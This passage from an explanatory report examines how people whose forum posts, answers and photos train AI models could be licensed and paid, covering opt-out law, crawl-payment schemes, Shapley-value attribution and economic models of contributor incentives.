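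| Really Simple Licensing | Site owner | No terms are stated | Site owner | Licence records and server blocks |
| Payment per crawl | Site owner | No charge | Site owner | A record of each page request |
| Internet Engineering Task Force preferences | Usually the site owner | No preference is stated | Nobody | No built-in check |

The default matters because most people never change a setting. If only 5% of contributors change it, an opt-out scheme keeps the work of 95% in the corpus, while an opt-in scheme includes the work of only 5%.

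EU copyright law uses an opt-out system. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for automated analysis unless the rights-holder has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must normally be machine-readable. Research organisations may copy works for scientific research even if the rights-holder objects. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for honouring opt-outs. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the copying exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised, but the ruling was still open to appeal.

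This opt-out is of little practical use to someone who answers questions on a company's site, because the company controls robots.txt even though the contributor owns the copyright. A programmer who objects to training can't attach a machine-readable refusal to an individual answer unless the site provides a way to do so.

With individual opt-in, work is licensed only if the contributor agrees. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI training licence, which they could refuse. Opt-in is practical for publishers because they already have contracts with their authors and know how to pay them, whereas a forum may have only a username and an old email address. Asking can also cause resentment, as the Australian publisher Black Inc found when it asked authors to sign AI agreements, an episode Peukert and colleagues mention.

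Collective licensing avoids millions of separate negotiations. A society bargains for its members, collects the fees and divides them, as music societies have done for decades. In September 2025, the Swedish society STIM introduced a licence for training AI on music. A data cooperative goes further by giving members control of the data. The Swiss health cooperative MIDATA lets members decide which research projects may use their records. Neither arrangement gives contributors much bargaining power over old Stack Overflow answers, which anyone can already copy under their Creative Commons licence.

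Creative Commons, the non-profit that wrote that licence, proposed CC signals in June 2025. The holder of a large collection could use them to ask AI developers to give credit, contribute to the collection's upkeep, support the wider community, or make their models open. The requests would rely mainly on social pressure, although a holder could also write them into a contract.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site publish machine-readable terms, which can include a charge for each crawl or for each time a model uses the content in an answer. Reddit was among its first backers in September 2025, and version 1.0 was released that December. Under a payment system Cloudflare introduced in July 2025, the server responds to a crawler's page request with a price and delivers the page only if the crawler agrees to pay. This is easier to verify than most schemes because every request goes through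 the server, but it can't show what the developer does with the page afterwards.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, formed a group in 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary for stating preferences about how AI uses online content. With this vocabulary, a site could permit search but refuse training without knowing the name of every crawler. The group missed its first target of August 2025. The standard would only let sites state a preference, so developers could still ignore it unless a law or contract required them to comply.

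### What a contributor would earn

Google's reported payments to Reddit give a rough idea of what contributors could earn. At the end of 2023 Reddit held just over 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments. The calculation below assumes that:

- Reddit passes on all $60 million a year and spends nothing on administration.
- The payment covers the 17 billion posts and comments that existed at the end of 2023.
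- In the version that pays by influence, 1% of these items provide half the value to the AI model (an illustrative figure).

| Way of dividing the money | Payment per item per year | Someone with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.35 cents | $3.53 |
| By influence, top 1% of items | 17.6 cents | $176 |
| By influence, other 99% | 0.18 cents | $1.78 |

Equal shares would give almost nobody a financial reason to write. Payment by influence would give an expert $176 a year if all 1,000 of their posts were in the top 1%. A specialist hired at $100 an hour would earn that in under two hours.

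A smaller archive could pay more per post. If Stack Overflow divided its entire annual revenue of $115 million among its 58 million posts, contributors would receive about $2 per post each year. Actual payments would be lower, because the revenue includes products unrelated to training and the company has to pay its staff. If licensing brought in a tenth of that revenue, again an invented share, and all of it went to contributors, someone with 1,000 posts would receive about $200 a year.

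These payments also reward work that contributors have already done. A site that wanted new answers could divide the money among new posts instead. Fischer reported that Reddit's archive had grown to more than 27 billion posts and comments by the third quarter of 2026, which means roughly 3.6 billion new ones a year. Dividing $60 million among those would pay about 1.7 cents each.

### Paying by influence

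Peukert and colleagues propose paying creators royalties whenever a developer trains on their work, with bonuses if the resulting model succeeds commercially. They would pay the most active contributors more, because photographers with several pictures in the Unsplash dataset cut their uploads more than those with only one. They also suggest auctions and exchanges for data, modelled on those for online advertising.

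The hard part is measuring how much each person's work contributed. One method is the Shapley value, from game theory. Each person receives the average value their work adds, taken over every possible order in which contributors could be added to the training data. In this example, two people have posted the same fact, a third has posted a different one, and each fact is worth $60 to the developer.

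| Contributor | Equal shares | Model's loss if this person alone leaves | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who posted the first fact | $40 | $0 | $30 |
| Ben, who also posted the first fact | $40 | $0 | $30 |
| Chloe, who posted the second fact | $40 | $60 | $60 |

If each person were paid only for the loss their own withdrawal would cause, Ana and Ben would get nothing, even though the model needs a contribution from one of them. Payments based on the Shapley value would divide the $60 between Ana and Ben and also pay Chloe for posting something nobody else had.

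An exact calculation is impractical for a large model because the developer would have to train a model on every combination of contributors, and twenty contributors can be combined in more than a million ways. Estimates take less computation, but contributors would have to trust the developer to calculate them correctly. Contributors can also cheat. If Ana posts the same fact from a second account, three accounts share the $60 and Ana's two collect $40 instead of $30.

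Auctions have a more basic problem on the public web, because a developer won't bid for an answer it can read for free. They would work better for experts' unpublished work or material behind a login. Peukert and colleagues accept that the royalties they propose would need trusted intermediaries and reliable ways to trace data from training to output.

### Could AI push people towards harder answers?

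The economist Joshua Gans doubts that AI will exhaust its supply of human contributions. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, models a site like Stack Overflow, where each contributor would like a question answered but would rather someone else did the work. The site shows a question to one contributor at a time. That person answers if the benefit of doing so is at least as large as the benefit of leaving it to others. The two are equal when

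αV + u − (C + ĉ) = δ × αV × p / [1 − (1 − p)δ]

V is the answer's value to all users, and α is the fraction of that value a contributor feels. The personal reward for answering, such as reputation, is u. C is the part of the cost that is the same for everyone, and ĉ is the highest additional cost at which a contributor will still answer. The chance that the next contributor answers is p, and δ measures patience. When δ is near 1, a delay hardly matters.

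In the model, AI immediately answers the questions that take the least effort. The remaining questions are harder, so the next contributor is less likely to answer them. People then have less reason to wait for someone else, and they become willing to put more effort into an answer than before.

In the following example, αV is 0.6, δ is 0.9, u equals C, and the additional costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. AI can handle anything with an additional cost below 0.15.

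| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost people will accept | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Range of costs people cover | 0 to 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.28 |
| Chance that the next contributor answers | 21% | 13% |

Gans concludes that the range of available training data expands, which is true if AI's own answers count. The part of the range supplied by people shrinks in width from 0.21 to 0.13. This happens for any values in the equation, because people make harder contributions only when others have become less likely to answer. The model therefore predicts that people's contributions will become harder but not more numerous.

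Much of this matches what happened. The remaining questions on Stack Overflow became harder on average, people who regularly answered questions wrote fewer answers, and first answers took longer to arrive on the network's Ethereum site. But the model assumes a fixed group of contributors and looks at one question at a time, leaving out the possibility that experts stop visiting because there are too few questions. Stack Overflow's chief executive told an interviewer in December 2025 that complex questions "still get asked on Stack because there's no other place", according to Sherwood News. The site does still get complex questions, but far fewer than before ChatGPT.

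Payment works less well in this model once AI is available. Gans replaces the personal reward u with a fee w for each correct answer. When AI can already answer everything people would write unpaid, the fee must reach C + c − αV before anyone contributes, where c is the highest additional cost that AI can cover. This minimum fee rises as AI improves. With C at 0.2 and αV at 0.6, it is 0.1 if c is 0.5 and 0.3 if c is 0.7.

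A higher fee also makes it more likely that someone else will answer, which gives each contributor another reason to wait. As a result, a developer may decline to pay for some answers that would be worth more to society than they cost.

Gans sets u to zero in this part of the model, which assumes that the voluntary reward has already gone, so the model can't show whether payment would drive it away. Gans recognises that people may resent giving their work to commercial AI companies, which could reduce contributions and make everyone worse off. A site could also close if it lost too much advertising revenue, and AI developers might then have to support it.

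### Why ownership alone may not help

Farboodi and colleagues argue that even if contributors had stronger property rights, there would be too little good work. In their model, many creators try to describe the best answer to a question. Each chooses how much effort to put into accuracy, and one AI company buys and combines the results. Creators' errors are correlated, so one person's work partly reveals what another's would have added.

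In the theoretical model, nobody creates anything if the company can use all work for free. If creators own their work and can sell it without transaction costs, its combined quality is exactly half of what would be best for society.

The half can arise in a simple case. Suppose a creator produces work of quality k at a cost of k²/2, and each unit of quality is worth m to the company. The best outcome for society maximises mk − k²/2, which gives k = m. But to get quality k, the company must offer a price of k per unit, so it pays k² in total. It therefore maximises mk − k² and chooses k = m/2.

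Correlation between creators' errors reduces m. With ten creators, m is 1 and the price is 0.5 if their errors are uncorrelated, but a correlation of 0.5 lowers m to about 0.18 and the price to 0.09. The best level of quality falls in the same proportion, because redundant work is also worth less to society. In this simple case, the shortfall of one half therefore comes entirely from having a single buyer. Farboodi and colleagues blame both the buyer's power and correlation, but competition between AI companies might solve more of the problem than their discussion suggests.

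They also predict an "originality penalty" in a second version of the model, where some creators largely follow the prevailing view and others don't. Compared with the best outcome for society, the market reduces the effort of the most original creators by nearly half but hardly changes that of conventional ones. Underpaying original creators does more damage because their effort would be worth much more to society, not because the company pays them a lower rate.

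The loss of unusual photographs after the Unsplash release is consistent with such a penalty. But Unsplash gave the pictures away, so the loss isn't evidence about a market in which photographers could set terms.

The model suits volunteers poorly. It predicts that nobody will create anything without pay, yet people have written billions of Reddit posts unpaid. The creators in the model have no interest in helping others or building a reputation, and they can't sell directly to readers. The model describes a freelance writer or professional photographer better than a programmer who answers questions in their spare time.

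Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary like the American music societies ASCAP and BMI. It would negotiate for many creators together and set a minimum price. AI companies would pay a large fixed fee for access and a small additional charge for each amount of data. The intermediary would then pay creator i

(1 − τ)Rᵢ + γσᵢC(kᵢ)

where R is the revenue from that person's work, τ is the share deducted to support original work, σ is an originality score, C(k) is the cost of producing the work, and γ sets the size of the bonus.

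Suppose two doctors each spend time worth $100 on an article. One article covers a common illness, earns $100 in revenue and has an originality score of 0.1. The other covers a rare illness, earns $20 and has a score of 0.9. If the deduction τ is 10%, it raises $12 for bonuses, and the bonuses use the full amount when γ is 0.12. The first doctor's payment falls from $100 to $91.20, and the second's rises from $20 to $28.80. The second doctor still loses money on the article unless the deduction is much larger.

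A false claim about the rare illness might get a higher originality score than a true one, because nobody else has made it. The intermediary would also have to know what each article cost to write, and creators would have an incentive to exaggerate that cost. If members controlled the intermediary, the majority, whose work is conventional, could vote to abolish the bonus, so Farboodi and colleagues suggest giving more votes to people with unusual work. They describe this design as preliminary.

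Their long-term prediction that models will deteriorate as original creators leave is also a conjecture. They assume that AI-generated data adds no new information, which is doubtful in programming, where a model can run new software and learn from the results.

### Do pay, credit or control change behaviour?

No study has randomly offered experts better licensing terms and measured whether they contributed more. The closest evidence is about other kinds of reward and sites that changed their rules.

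Small payments can reduce people's effort. Gneezy and Rustichini tested this in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) by sending Israeli school pupils to collect money for charity. Pupils who were promised 1% of what they collected raised less than those who received nothing. Pupils promised 10% raised more than those promised 1%, but no more than the unpaid pupils. A forum that sent its best contributors $3.53 a year might likewise make contributing feel like a badly paid job instead of a favour. But experts are very different from pupils collecting donations, and a contributor may see a royalty as a sign of respect.

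The evidence for recognition is stronger. In a 2012 experiment on Wikipedia, the sociologists Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt gave awards to a random selection of the site's most productive editors. Over the next three months, these editors were about 60% more productive than similar editors who received no award. The award appeared to come from a fellow editor and recognized work on the encyclopedia. A chatbot's automatic credit to a username may not have the same effect, especially if few readers click on it.

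Giving people control may not bring them back once they have lost trust. On DeviantArt, digital artists kept publishing less even after the site stopped including their work in AI training by default. The site kept its image generator, so the artists may have objected to more than the training. Peukert and colleagues also describe research on Graffiti Kingdom, an art platform that banned AI tools. Creators who stayed became more active, but those with copyright concerns became less active.

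Some companies have combined control with pay, as Unsplash did with Unsplash+. The stock photo company Shutterstock has a fund for contributors whose images go into AI datasets. In 2025, Peukert and colleagues thought it was still unclear whether such measures would work.

Reddit's growth suggests that many people will keep contributing without any of these. Its archive grew by about 10 billion posts and comments in less than three years after the end of 2023, while it was selling access to them. Visits also surged after the Google and OpenAI deals, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). Nobody knows how much people would have posted without the deals, and some of the new posts are advertisements or were written by AI. The total also doesn't show whether experts stayed, because they could have left without visibly changing it. Still, the growth is evidence against the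 idea that unpaid licensing will empty any site that tries it.

### Who could afford the licences

Licensing everything would favour large developers such as Google, because most universities and small companies couldn't afford it. At one cent each, the 9.7 billion web documents that the Olmo team kept would have cost $97 million. A developer would also have to buy many pages that it later discarded, since it can't judge a page before reading it.

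The intermediary's large fixed fee would have the same effect. Farboodi and colleagues' model includes only one AI company, so it can't show how the fee would affect competition. Fees based on a developer's revenue, or free access for research, would reduce the problem but leave less money for contributors.

Requiring consent can also distort a corpus. Suppose a corpus starts with equal amounts of text from doctors and from companies selling food supplements. If 80% of the companies agreed to training but only 20% of the doctors did, it would end up with four times as much text from the companies. Peukert and colleagues warn that the European opt-out may already bias training data and make models worse. This is plausible because reputable news outlets tend to block AI crawlers. Paying more for underrepresented material could help if its owners were willing to sell.

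### Questions that a licence can't bring back

Better licensing terms would not bring back an expert who left because there were too few questions to answer. Stack Overflow's revenue roughly doubled after ChatGPT appeared, according to Sherwood News, yet new questions almost disappeared.

A site could use its licensing income to find questions that chatbots answer badly and pay experts to answer them in public. At $100 an hour, the $60 million that Google reportedly pays Reddit each year would buy 600,000 hours of experts' time, whereas dividing it equally among existing posts would pay a third of a cent per post. But like other commissioned work, these answers would miss problems the site didn't know about.
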